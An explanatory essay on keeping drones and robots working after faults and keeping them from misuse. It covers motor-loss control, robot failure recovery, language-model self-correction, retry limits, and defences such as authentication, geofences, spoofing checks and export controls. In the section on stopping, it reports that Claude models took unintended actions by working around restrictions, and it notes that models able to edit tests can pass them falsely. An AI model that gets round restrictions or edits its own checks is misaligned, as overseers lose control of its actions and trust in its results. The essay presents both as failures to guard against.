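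In 2014 Mueller and D'Andrea, in *Stability and control of a quadrocopter*, showed how to fly like this. The body spins faster and faster until air resistance balances the twist, at a rate of

$$r = \frac{\kappa}{\gamma}\,(f_1 - f_2 + f_3)$$

where $\gamma$ is the drag coefficient. For their half-kilogram quadrotor this came to about three turns a second. The software steers by tilting the axis of the spin, which points some of the thrust sideways.

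In the flight test, the researchers disabled one propeller while the quadrotor was hovering at two metres. For the first 0.62 seconds it used only the two motors beside the disabled propeller, to build up spin, and then the main controller took over. The quadrotor held its position, moved a metre sideways on command and landed softly. It also took off and flew with two opposite propellers missing, although it stayed about 2.4 metres from the commanded height because the spinning propellers produced less thrust than expected. Flight on a single propeller worked only in simulation, with motors twice as strong as the real ones. Mueller and D'Andrea did not cover the loss of two neighbouring propellers. Their controller also didn't have to detect the failure, since the researchers had caused it.

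The method also needs spare thrust. Each motor on the test aircraft normally produced 1.23 newtons in a hover, but after the loss two of them had to produce about 2.05. All four motors together must therefore be able to lift roughly 1.7 times the aircraft's weight. This quadrotor could lift three times its weight. A similar one carrying a parcel that reduced this to 1.5 times the total weight would sink, and better software could not prevent it.

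A drone with six motors, such as Amazon's MK30, can usually satisfy the four equations in many ways. If one motor dies, the software can often find a solution that sets that motor's thrust to zero and keeps the nose steady. Whether it can depends on which way each propeller turns. But the extra structure adds weight and reduces the payload, as Mueller explained on Robohub.

More recent work combines this kind of flight with detection and navigation. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* reports a detection time of 27 milliseconds in the sponge test, where a quadrotor lost half a metre of height, which confirms that nearly all of that loss happened during the recovery. In simulated flights along a figure of eight, the system saved the drone after 90 per cent of propeller losses, compared with 60 per cent for an earlier method, with 20 flights in each set.

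The same system flew a real quadrotor between trees in an unknown forest, through gaps less than a metre wide, while the aircraft was spinning as fast as twice a second. Small plates on the landing gear slowed the spin, and a lidar with an all-round view kept the map usable. After a motor failure, the path planner also lowered its acceleration limit, on the cautious assumption that the opposite motor contributed nothing. Strong wind and the loss of two rotors remain unsolved problems.

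### Controllers that learn to compensate

A motor can also weaken without stopping, because of wear, overheating or a chipped propeller. The allocation equations still work if the software has data on which motor has lost thrust and how much. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) compares several ways of solving them for each failed motor, then sets a fixed rule for choosing the method based on the motor's position.

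A learned controller can compensate for a fault without explicitly diagnosing it. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network by reinforcement learning, in which it improves its score through trial and error. The network corrects an ordinary flight controller's commands by up to 20 per cent. A second network uses the last second of commands and movements to infer how the aircraft currently responds.

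In simulation, Kim and colleagues slowed one motor by 10 to 20 per cent. Thrust depends on the square of the speed, so this removed up to 36 per cent of that motor's thrust. The new controller succeeded in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 86 for an older learned design and 53 for the ordinary controller alone. The last comparison favours the new controller, because the ordinary one had no way of handling faults. Success required only staying within 17 centimetres of the target for one second. The team did not test complete motor failure.

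*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) reports a similar result. A learned controller recovered from considerable simulated pushes with all four thrusters altered by 10 to 20 per cent, although it had never trained on such faults. A controller that calculated its commands from a physical model failed in almost every test, but its model still assumed healthy thrusters. According to the paper, it should do much better if software estimates the fault and updates the model.

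Tests on real aircraft are less common. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers the loss of one propeller, leaves hardware experiments to future work. In *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025), researchers cut all the motors of a real quadcopter for one to three seconds, then let a learned controller restart them. The controller recovered the aircraft in all 13 trials, even when it was tumbling. Thirteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of one in five. The trials also did not test permanent motor failure, because all the motors worked again when the controller took over. Recovery also requires enough height, since the aircraft falls about 44 metres in three seconds.

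Collisions are a different problem, because the impact disturbs the software's estimates of position and speed. *REFLEX* (2026) describes a learned recovery controller that steadies soft-bodied quadrotors without using position, speed, heading or height. This seems sensible, since those values are the most likely to be wrong just after a drone has clipped a cable.

### Two damaged drones and one landing pad

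To test how its MK30 drone handles a lost motor, Amazon uses software to stop a motor, its speed controller or a propeller at different points in a flight. The drone must then stay in the air, return and land on a pad reserved for such cases.

In September 2024 two drones collided during one of these tests at Pendleton. According to an FAA account reported by Drone News Africa, the first drone completed a mock delivery, lost a motor as planned and headed for the alternate pad. Operators then launched a second test flight by mistake. That drone also lost a motor as planned, during its climb, and headed for the same pad. A manager recognised the sound of the second failure and shouted for someone to land that drone, but the order came too late. The drones collided about 130 feet (40 metres) above the pad, locked wings and spiralled to the ground. DroneXL (2025) describes the launches as simultaneous,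 which doesn't fit the FAA's sequence.

Both drones had compensated for a dead motor well enough to fly to the pad. They collided because each flew there as if the pad were free. Amazon then changed its procedures and training, which addresses the mistaken launch. A software lock would be more dependable. It would reserve the pad for the first drone to divert, block new launches until that drone had landed, and send any other drone that needed to divert to a different site. In commercial service, two drones could need the pad at once without any operator error, for example if a hailstorm damaged both.

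### Repairing a failed step

Compensation lets a machine continue what it was doing, but a robot that fails at one step of a task has to change its plan. In the usual loop, as Dong and colleagues describe it, the software compares new observations with the current subgoal after each action, records the outcome, and then continues, retries, makes a new plan, asks for help or stops.

The comparison needs evidence of the result. A robot that has closed its gripper may not be holding the cup, and one that has finished scrubbing may not have cleaned it. A delivery drone can likewise open its hatch without releasing the parcel. A 5-pound parcel is about 6 per cent of a loaded MK30's weight, so dropping it should cut the thrust needed to hover by the same share. If the thrust doesn't change, the parcel is probably still on board.

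Diagnosis is harder because one symptom can have several causes. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the arm may have moved too late. Each cause needs a different correction. A fresh camera image would fix an outdated position estimate but not a wrong grip. A robot can also gather evidence by acting, for example by pushing the cup gently to see how it moves.

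Before trying again, the software has to check that the step's starting conditions still hold. The first attempt may have cracked the cup or pushed it out of reach, or a person may have put a hand in to help. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which the original plan can't continue. The robot then needs a recovery step, such as setting the cup upright or backing the arm away, before it retries.

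Several systems have shown gains from this loop. In *Code-as-Monitor* (2025), a vision-language model writes short programs that check geometric conditions while the robot moves, such as whether a carried object stays level. Under severe disturbances, its success rate was 28.7 per cent higher than that of the comparison methods, and it finished tasks 31.8 per cent faster. *FailSafe* (2025) generated simulated failures and movements to recover from them, then trained a model on the pairs. Adding that model to three existing robot controllers raised their success by up to 22.6 per cent on average. The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a controller on its own attempts and on corrections from human operators, and reported that this roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks.

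Retrying can only help with failures that the robot detects. The ReAP monitor caught 51 of the π0 controller's 60 failures in 150 simulated runs. If the robot had safely restarted after every alarm, and each new attempt had the same 60 per cent chance of success, it would have completed about 119 runs, or 80 per cent. This estimate is optimistic because tasks that fail once tend to be harder than average.

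The same problem limits repeated attempts. Suppose a robot succeeds on 70 per cent of first grasps. If its failures were independent, two tries would succeed 91 per cent of the time and three tries 97 per cent. But if one cup in five has a shape the gripper can't hold, and the robot has an 87.5 per cent chance of grasping the others on each try, the first-try rate is still 70 per cent, yet two tries reach only 79 per cent and further tries can't raise the rate above 80 per cent. Only a different method, such as suction or a person's hand, helps with the remaining cups.

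### Revising an answer

A language model checking its own reasoning usually has only the question and the answer it has just written, whereas a robot that drops a cup can look at the table to see what happened. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewing their answers helps models correct them. They prompted models to answer questions, find problems in their answers, and then improve them. In a separate test, they used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right.

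| Model and questions | First answer correct | After one review | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 85.5% |

Results improved only when an answer key was used to decide when to stop, and reviewing without one made every result worse. Some earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction because they used such a key. It helps a lot on multiple-choice questions. With five options, a model that got 75.8 per cent of questions right would reach about 82 per cent by replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the other four.

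A little arithmetic explains the losses. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The accuracy after the review is

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,f - a\,b$$

so the review helps only if $(1-a)f$ is larger than $ab$. For GPT-4 on school maths, where $a$ was 95.5 per cent, the model had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it broke right ones. The better the first answers, the more accurate the review has to be, for the same reason that most alarms are false when failures are rare.

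Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to review better, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method is called SCoRe. Simply showing a model examples of good corrections had worked badly, partly because the model learned to correct the mistakes in the examples instead of its own, and partly because it learned to change almost nothing. In SCoRe the model practises on its own first attempts. A first stage of training improves the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's. In the next stage, the model trains on both attempts, and the second earns a bonus for progress:

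$$\text{reward}_2 = r(y_2) + \alpha\,\big[r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big]$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two attempts, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is positive when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer and negative when it spoils a right one. Without the bonus, a model can do well by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

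On a set of competition maths problems, the original model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent accuracy when it revised its answers. After SCoRe training, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The original model changed 30 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones and the trained model about 2 per cent, while the share of wrong answers fixed rose only from about 10 to 14 per cent.

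*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this kind of correction within a single long answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model by rewarding correct final answers, without giving it examples of how to reason. During training, the model began to go back over its own steps and try other approaches, and its score on a US maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The rise can't be attributed to self-correction alone, because the model also learned to reason at greater length.

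*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the habit more directly, on 14 models without this kind of reasoning training. The benchmark places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers, even though they could correct the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut these failures by 89 per cent, so the models could often recognise their mistakes but didn't check for them unprompted.

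The claim in the 2023 paper's title no longer holds for mathematics, where a model can recheck each step. It still holds for tasks in which rereading adds nothing, such as the visual questions tested by Kelly and colleagues. If a model miscounts the people on a lawn, a closer or clearer image will help more than a second look at the same one.

### Why an outside check matters

SCoRe and DeepSeek-R1 relied on outside checks only during training, when software compared the answers with known solutions. A check is even more valuable if it is available while the model is working. If the software stops as soon as the check accepts an answer, and the check never rejects a right one, then $b$ is zero in the formula for reviews, and extra attempts can only help.

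Proof checkers come close to this. A program such as Lean reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. When it rejects a proof, it reports where the error is, which the model can use to revise the proof. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) proved 88.1 per cent of a standard set of problems within 32 attempts each, and 90.4 per cent when it could also revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. The gain is modest, but every accepted proof is valid. The checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended, so a person still has to read the statement.

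Tests for ordinary software are weaker because they cover only some inputs. Suppose a set of tests passes 5 per cent of wrong programs, and a model keeps writing programs until one passes. If a fifth of its programs are right, about 17 per cent of those that pass will be wrong. On a harder problem, where only 2 per cent are right, 71 per cent of those that pass will be wrong. The harder the problem, the more likely a program is to have passed because of a gap in the tests, and trying again doesn't change that. A model that can edit the tests can pass even more easily, so it shouldn't be able to edit them.

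### When to stop trying

A retry limit can come from the same reasoning as the cups. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that the method can never complete, and $q$ the chance of success per try on the rest. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next try works is

$$P_{\text{next}} = \frac{(1-s)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{s + (1-s)(1-q)^n}$$

Each failure is evidence that the method is wrong for the task. If one cup in five is impossible and each attempt on the others succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, the first retry works 29 per cent of the time, the second 5 per cent and the third less than 1 per cent.

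The limit also depends on how much harm a retry can do. For example, a drone might be hovering over a garden with a jammed parcel. Completing the delivery is worth €10, and each further attempt carries a one in 50,000 chance of €50,000 of damage, or €1 on average. With the same probabilities as for the cups, the first retry is worth about €2.90 before subtracting this €1, and the second only about 50 cents. The drone should therefore retry once and, if that fails, fly home with the parcel. These values are illustrative, but in a real system the limit should also be lower for dangerous actions than for harmless ones.

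Retry limits can multiply by accident. If the gripper software allows three tries, the planner calls it three times, and the task manager runs the plan three times, the robot may attempt the same grasp 27 times. A single limit for the whole task prevents this, and it should cover time and battery use as well as the number of attempts.

Whether an action can be undone matters more than how many times the machine has tried it. A robot can put a cup down again, and a coding agent can restore a saved copy of a file, but a drone can't take back a parcel it has dropped, and nobody can unsend an email. Even repeating an action can be unsafe. If a program sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, sending it again may pay twice, so well-designed payment systems give each request a unique number and ignore duplicates. A sensible system tries reversible corrections first and requires a person's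 approval before any step that can't be undone.

An AI system should end an attempt when it meets a restriction, not look for a way around it. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that when its Claude models took unintended actions, they had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A retry counter might not catch this, because each workaround is a new action. The software has to distinguish a denial of permission from an ordinary failure, which may justify trying another method.

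Asking a person works only if the machine can wait for the answer without doing harm and has a default if none comes. Waymo's stalled robotaxis could not wait without doing harm. To help the person decide, the request should include what failed, what the machine has already tried and what it will do next. A drone with a jammed parcel could send a picture of the hatch and start flying home at once, since the operator can still turn it round if they have a better idea.

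## Keeping drones and robots from being turned into weapons

The fallbacks described so far make a drone more reliable for whoever controls it, including someone who wants to use it as a weapon. Preventing such use takes separate defences, and which ones work depends on who the attacker is and what they can access.

### Four adversaries

An owner who modifies a product has bought it legally, knows the passwords and can work on it undisturbed for months. Securing the radio link does not stop the owner, who has the key. The useful defences are to make the hardware or software hard to alter and to limit what the machine can physically do.

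Someone who steals a drone doesn't have its credentials, so requiring a login before takeoff, encrypting the stored keys and letting the company lock a missing drone can all make the stolen drone useless as an aircraft. The thief can still remove the motors and battery and use those.

A remote hijacker has to work through the drone's radio link, its satellite receiver or the company's servers. Authenticated commands are the main defence. Sales controls are irrelevant because the hijacker doesn't buy anything. A hijacker who breaks into the servers may take control of the whole fleet, whereas a thief usually gets one drone at a time.

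A state that buys drones in bulk has money and engineers, and the police can't deter it. Its engineers can replace the flight computer, which removes every software lock. That leaves physical limits and sales controls, and a state can evade sales controls by buying through dealers abroad.

The ratings in this table come from that reasoning, not from tests:

| Defence | Owner | Thief | Remote hijacker | State |
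|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | None | Some | Strong | None |
| Signed software, secure start-up | Some | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Geofence | Weak | Some | Some | Weak |
| Remote identification | Some | Weak | None | None |
| Remote disabling | Weak | Some | None | Weak |
| Limits on payload and release | Some | Some | Some | Weak |
| Sales controls | Weak | None | None | Some |

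Amazon operates its delivery drones itself and doesn't sell them, so it has to worry mainly about thieves and hijackers, and about employees, who have some of an owner's advantages. A company that sells camera drones or robot dogs to the public faces all four adversaries.

### Locks on commands and software

Authentication lets a drone check that a command came from its operator. The operator's computer attaches a short tag $t$ to each command:

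$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m, n)$$

Here $m$ is the command, $n$ is a number that rises with every message, $k$ is a secret key stored at both ends, and MAC (message authentication code) is a standard formula for producing such tags. The drone calculates the tag itself and ignores any command whose tag doesn't match. Because $n$ keeps rising, an attacker can't record a "land" command and send it again later.

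The drone messaging system MAVLink can sign each message with an optional 48-bit tag. A random guess at the tag has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of being right, so an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would need about 8,900 years on average. Stealing the key is far easier, especially if many machines share it. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The set-up used the same built-in keys in every robot, and an attacker could take over one robot and use it to infect others nearby. If each machine has its own key, someone who steals one key gains control of only that machine.

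To protect software updates from tampering, the developer signs each one with a private key that never leaves the company. The drone checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to sign updates. Secure start-up repeats the check whenever the drone switches on. A small program in the chip's permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the flight software. If a check finds an altered program, start-up stops.

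A signature proves who issued the software but doesn't prove that it is safe. The update behind the Pendleton crashes, for example, was Amazon's own. Signing also doesn't protect against an authorised user who gives harmful but ordinary commands, such as flying to an address and opening the hatch.

### Signatures age

Many products sign their software with RSA, whose public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can sign software as the manufacturer. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September 2026 with the help of its model Claude. The public record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until earlier that month. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre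 graphics processors.

The number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers of this size, needs an amount of work that grows roughly as

$$W(N) \approx \exp\left[\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\ln N\right)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right]$$

By this formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit one. These ratios are rough and hold only if nobody finds a better method.

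A drone or warehouse robot may stay in service for ten years or more, so its signatures have to resist the attacks of the 2030s. Secure start-up makes this harder because it relies on a public key in permanent memory. Once attackers can forge signatures for that key, the drone will install their software as if it came from the company, and the company can no longer prove that its own fixes are genuine.

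Long-lived machines therefore need cryptography that the company can replace. Designers can store several public keys of different types in the chip and let the company retire them one by one, so that it can switch to a stronger key while the old one is still safe. They can also put the keys in a module that technicians can swap during maintenance. Either method adds a way to change the keys, which also needs protection.

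### Why DJI gave up hard geofences

Geofences limit where a malfunctioning drone can go and can keep a careless owner from flying one near an airport. They are weaker against a determined owner, because they depend on the drone's software and satellite positioning, and the owner may be able to tamper with both.

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced geofencing in 2013. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* describes DJI's later rules, under which pilots with a verified account could unlock some zones themselves but needed DJI's permission to enter others. In January 2025, DJI turned its US no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but leaves the decision to them (DJI, 2025). It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier. It later extended the change to all remaining countries, starting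 on 17 November, and planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

In a reply to critics, DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had not made geofencing compulsory. DJI's zones around airports followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's maps. A pilot could also get instant approval from the FAA to fly near an airport, then have to wait while DJI's staff reviewed the same flight by hand. These reviews delayed public safety agencies on lifesaving work. DJI denied that politics played a part, and said that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk".

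The delays are the strongest of these reasons, since people can die if a fence keeps a rescue drone on the ground. But they justify faster unlocking as much as removing the fence. DJI could, for example, have tried to build a system that accepted the FAA's approvals automatically. Its claim that its geofencing had always been educational is hard to reconcile with zones that pilots could enter only with the company's permission. DJI also gave no accident figures to support its statement about Europe.

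Critics also used a weak example. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cites an unauthorised DJI drone that hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles on 9 January that year. The US change took effect four days later, so the old system had failed to prevent the collision.

### Number plates, off switches and hatches

Regulators have preferred remote identification, in which a drone broadcasts the equivalent of a number plate. This helps the police trace a pilot, which deters owners with something to lose. It cannot stop a flight, and an attacker can use a drone that doesn't broadcast. Still, if nearly all lawful drones broadcast an ID, a silent one near a stadium is easier to recognize as suspicious.

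Broadcasting can also endanger the pilot. DJI used to sell a receiver called AeroScope that picked up the identification signals its drones broadcast, which included the pilot's position. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, complained to the company that Russian forces were using AeroScope.

Remote disabling lets a company lock a missing drone, but a thief can prevent this by blocking the radio signal. An expiring permission is more dependable. Suppose a drone can take off only if it has received a signed permission from the company in the past 24 hours. A thief who blocks the signal also blocks the renewal, so the drone is grounded within a day. The drone should check the permission only before takeoff, so that an expiry mid-flight doesn't bring down a working aircraft. A long network failure would still ground the entire fleet, which is expensive but safe.

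Designers can limit where and when a working drone releases its payload. The hatch might open only at the address in a signed delivery order, and only within a few metres of the ground. This would hinder a hijacker who could steer the drone but not sign orders. It would not help if someone got a dangerous parcel into the depot, so the delivery company also has to control what its staff load.

### Capability caution

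An alternative to locking a capability is to leave it out of the machine, which Cawthorne and Devos (2020) recommend in *Capability caution in UAV design*. They define capability caution as "setting well-reasoned limits" to a drone's capabilities during the design phase. Manufacturers often describe drones as platforms that can carry anything, and try to maximise performance. Cawthorne and Devos want designers to decide how much capability is good enough for one particular task and add no more.

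One example is a drone designed to carry urgent blood samples from the Danish island of Ærø to the city of Svendborg, a 25-kilometre flight mostly over the sea. Its payload is limited to 85 grams, enough for two 10-millilitre samples, the required packaging and a temperature logger. Blood bags weigh about a kilogram, so the drone cannot carry them. It has no camera that could record people, and a geofence steers it back if the pilot leaves the approved corridor.

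The cargo bay has room only for the specified samples, and the motor starts only when a correctly shaped sample is inside. The bay then locks, and only authorised staff at the receiving hospital can open it. Cawthorne and Devos also suggest, for drones in general, that only a person with the right credentials should be able to launch one.

The 85-gram limit is probably the best of these protections, because nobody can remove it by changing the software. The shaped bay is weaker, since an attacker could make another object fit. The drone was still a proposal, with a prototype under construction, so nobody had yet tried to misuse it. Cawthorne and Devos accept that some misuse will remain possible and compare such measures to locking a bicycle.

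Low weight also makes accidents less harmful. Cawthorne and Devos cite studies in which the most energy a person can absorb without serious injury ranges from 25 to 200 joules, depending on the study and the part of the body. By one estimate, drones under 250 grams are harmless, and by another, those above about two kilograms can kill.

Amazon's MK30 carries up to 5 pounds (2.3 kilograms), about 27 times as much as the blood-sample drone, so its payload limit alone would prevent little misuse. Designers could apply capability caution in other ways, such as making the release mechanism fit only the company's own boxes. The drone needs cameras to find clear ground, but it could process the images on board and delete them, which would make it less useful for spying. It doesn't need to follow a moving person or accept attachments from other manufacturers, so designers could leave out both abilities.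 Requiring cargo before the motors start would need changes, because a delivery drone flies home empty.

Drones need some spare capacity for safety, but attackers could exploit it. The extra thrust that lets a quadrotor survive a lost motor would also let an attacker carry more, and the extra battery for diverting to another pad would let them fly further. Software can partly offset this risk. The hover-thrust check that detects an unreleased parcel could also detect a load much heavier than the delivery order implied, and the drone could then land immediately, although a dangerous load of the expected weight would pass this check.

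Specialised drones cost more to make. Cawthorne and Devos note that economies of scale push manufacturers to sell one product to both civilian and military customers, citing the Cumulus, a farming and mapping drone that became the military Heidrun. Attackers can also switch to another product. A cautious design protects its maker from supplying them, but it reduces total harm only if the alternatives are harder to get or use.

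### Consumer drones in the war in Ukraine

The Ukrainian army is a well-documented case of a state buying drones in bulk. Many people consider its cause just, but its purchases still test whether a manufacturer can keep its products out of a war. In October 2023 Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal said that Ukraine was in effect buying 60 per cent of DJI's world output of the Mavic, a small folding camera drone. Defense News' *Ukraine continues to snap up Chinese DJI drones for its defense* (2023) reports that DJI prohibits sales to militaries and said it had been unaware of the claim. The company had suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022.

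Shmyhal's figure is hard to check, but public records confirm that the purchases were large. Ukrinform's *Defence Procurement Agency is largest customer of drones in Prozorro* (2024) reports that the defence ministry's agency spent 2.5 billion hryvnias, roughly $60 million, on two Mavic models in 2024, through competitive tenders on the state's public procurement website. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Doubles Multicopter Drone Procurement in Early 2026* (2026) reports that the agency ordered a record number of multi-rotor drones in the first two months of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, with Mavics among the main models.

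The drones reached the front by routes that a ban on military sales doesn't cover. RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales* (2025) describes volunteers who collected Mavics from around the world, and central purchases of thousands at a time. A volunteer who buys two drones from a shop in another country looks like any other customer. A manufacturer could limit the number per buyer, but more volunteers could then buy the same total.

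The army did face shortages, including one in 2025 that RBC-Ukraine describes. Ukraine responded partly by making its own drones. *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* (Fulco) reports that the country relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022 and has since drastically reduced that reliance, though some essential parts remain difficult to replace. *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (Laichter, 2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose manufacturer says it has a range of up to 30 kilometres, about twice that of a Mavic. Sales controls can therefore delay a state and raise its costs, but with enough time and motivation it can develop a replacement, possibly a better one.

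Locks on finished drones also don't stop people from building weapons from parts. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian attack drone carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running AI models, chose its own target at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. A robotics researcher had already warned in The Conversation that weapons rules usually restrict raw materials or manufacturing, but people can assemble an autonomous drone at home from shared code and ordinary components. The researcher suggested that universities and companies set up review boards to flag research that others could turn into weapons, but acknowledged that these boards would have no power outside their own institutions.

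### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics organisations signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Videos of guns strapped to legged robots had been spreading online. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) quotes Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, on his concern about "makeshift efforts by individuals", that is, owners modifying a product.

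*Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the letter. The signatories promised not to weaponise their mobile robots or software, or support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, but did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

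The letter provided for no inspections or penalties and set no date for the technical features. Military Times' *Robotics companies don’t want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen?* (2022) cited the phrase "when possible" as a reason for scepticism. A video from July 2022 had already shown a Unitree robot firing a weapon reportedly fitted by a Russian hoverbike manufacturer. Customers could also buy from companies that had not signed, such as Ghost Robotics, which had displayed a robot dog with a gun on its back at a US Army trade event in 2021. Vetting is even harder for software like Open Robotics', because anyone can download it free without becoming a customer.

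Since then, armed Unitree robots have appeared with soldiers. Chinese state television has shown one accompanying Chinese troops on an exercise, according to *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that another, a version of the company's wheeled AS2-W, appeared in military drills in mid-2026. Unitree's promise did not keep its robots out of armed service, but these cases don't prove that the company broke it, because neither shows who fitted the weapons.

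Martina also traces the designs of Unitree's most successful robot dogs to research that the US Army helped fund, so military money contributed to a civilian product that an army then used. The Chinese military is interested in humanoid robots too. After the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the Chinese army's newspaper called for moving humanoid technology from laboratories to training grounds faster, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War* (2026).

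Governments have since imposed their own controls. In July 2026 the US communications regulator barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, citing national security (AP, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). Unitree's main existing models can stay on sale (Ma, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, 2026), so the rule does not stop an American from arming one.

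China will require export licences for certain items related to legged robots from 29 December 2026. The commerce ministry says the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026). Unlike a manufacturer's pledge, licensing gives officials the legal power to block exports to a foreign army, but it does not limit sales to China's own army.

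### When a safety feature helps the attacker

Outsiders may be able to trigger a safety feature such as a remote stop. In August 2023 somebody halted more than 20 trains in Poland by repeatedly broadcasting the railways' emergency-stop signal. Greenberg (2023), in *The Cheap Radio Hack That Disrupted Poland's Railway System*, explains that the old analogue radio system had no authentication, so the trains obeyed a signal from anyone. The result was mainly delays, because a stationary train is usually safe. The same attack on drones could be much worse. A company that makes 6,000 ten-minute flights over a 12-hour day has about 83 drones in the air on average, and a forged command to cut the motors could bring down every drone in flight at once.

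Authenticating stop commands is the obvious defense against forged ones, but a genuine stop will then fail if the drone's and operator's keys no longer match. Operators can test for a mismatch before every takeoff. Designers can also limit what a stop does. An ordinary stop should make a drone hold its position or land, while cutting the motors should require a separate key and work on only one drone at a time. A command to land the whole fleet could require two people.

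A bystander must be able to press the emergency-stop button on a robot's body without a password. An attacker standing next to the robot can press it too, but that stops only one machine. Easy access is acceptable when the attacker has to be present and can do little damage.

False satellite signals can also bring a drone down. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 test at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in which University of Texas researchers sent false signals to a hovering helicopter drone from several hundred metres away. The signals made the drone appear to be rising. The autopilot, working as designed, descended to correct the error, and a safety pilot had to take over before the drone hit the ground.

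A drone can check its satellite position against its barometer, accelerometers and cameras, and ignore the satellite position if they disagree. A false signal that shifts the position slowly enough can escape this check, as a drifting altitude sensor can. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages so that receivers can detect forged ones, but an attacker can still mislead a drone by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them a moment later.

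Jamming a drone's satellite signal is simpler than forging its position, and it is enough to steal a drone that lands whenever it loses the signal. A better fallback is to navigate by camera to a site the company controls, and to land elsewhere only if the drone can't stay in the air. This makes a real fault somewhat more dangerous, because the drone spends longer over people's houses.

The best-known drone lost to an adversary is an American RQ-170 surveillance aircraft that Iran captured in 2011. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS*, a textbook chapter, leaves open whether it failed or somebody interfered with its navigation. By 2016 Iran claimed to have copied the design. The chapter also discusses why the aircraft had no way to destroy itself. A delivery drone that destroyed itself could hurt people nearby, but it can erase its secret keys after an unplanned landing, lock its parcel bay and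 report its position. It should keep its flight records, which investigators will need, but encrypt them so that only the delivery company can read them.

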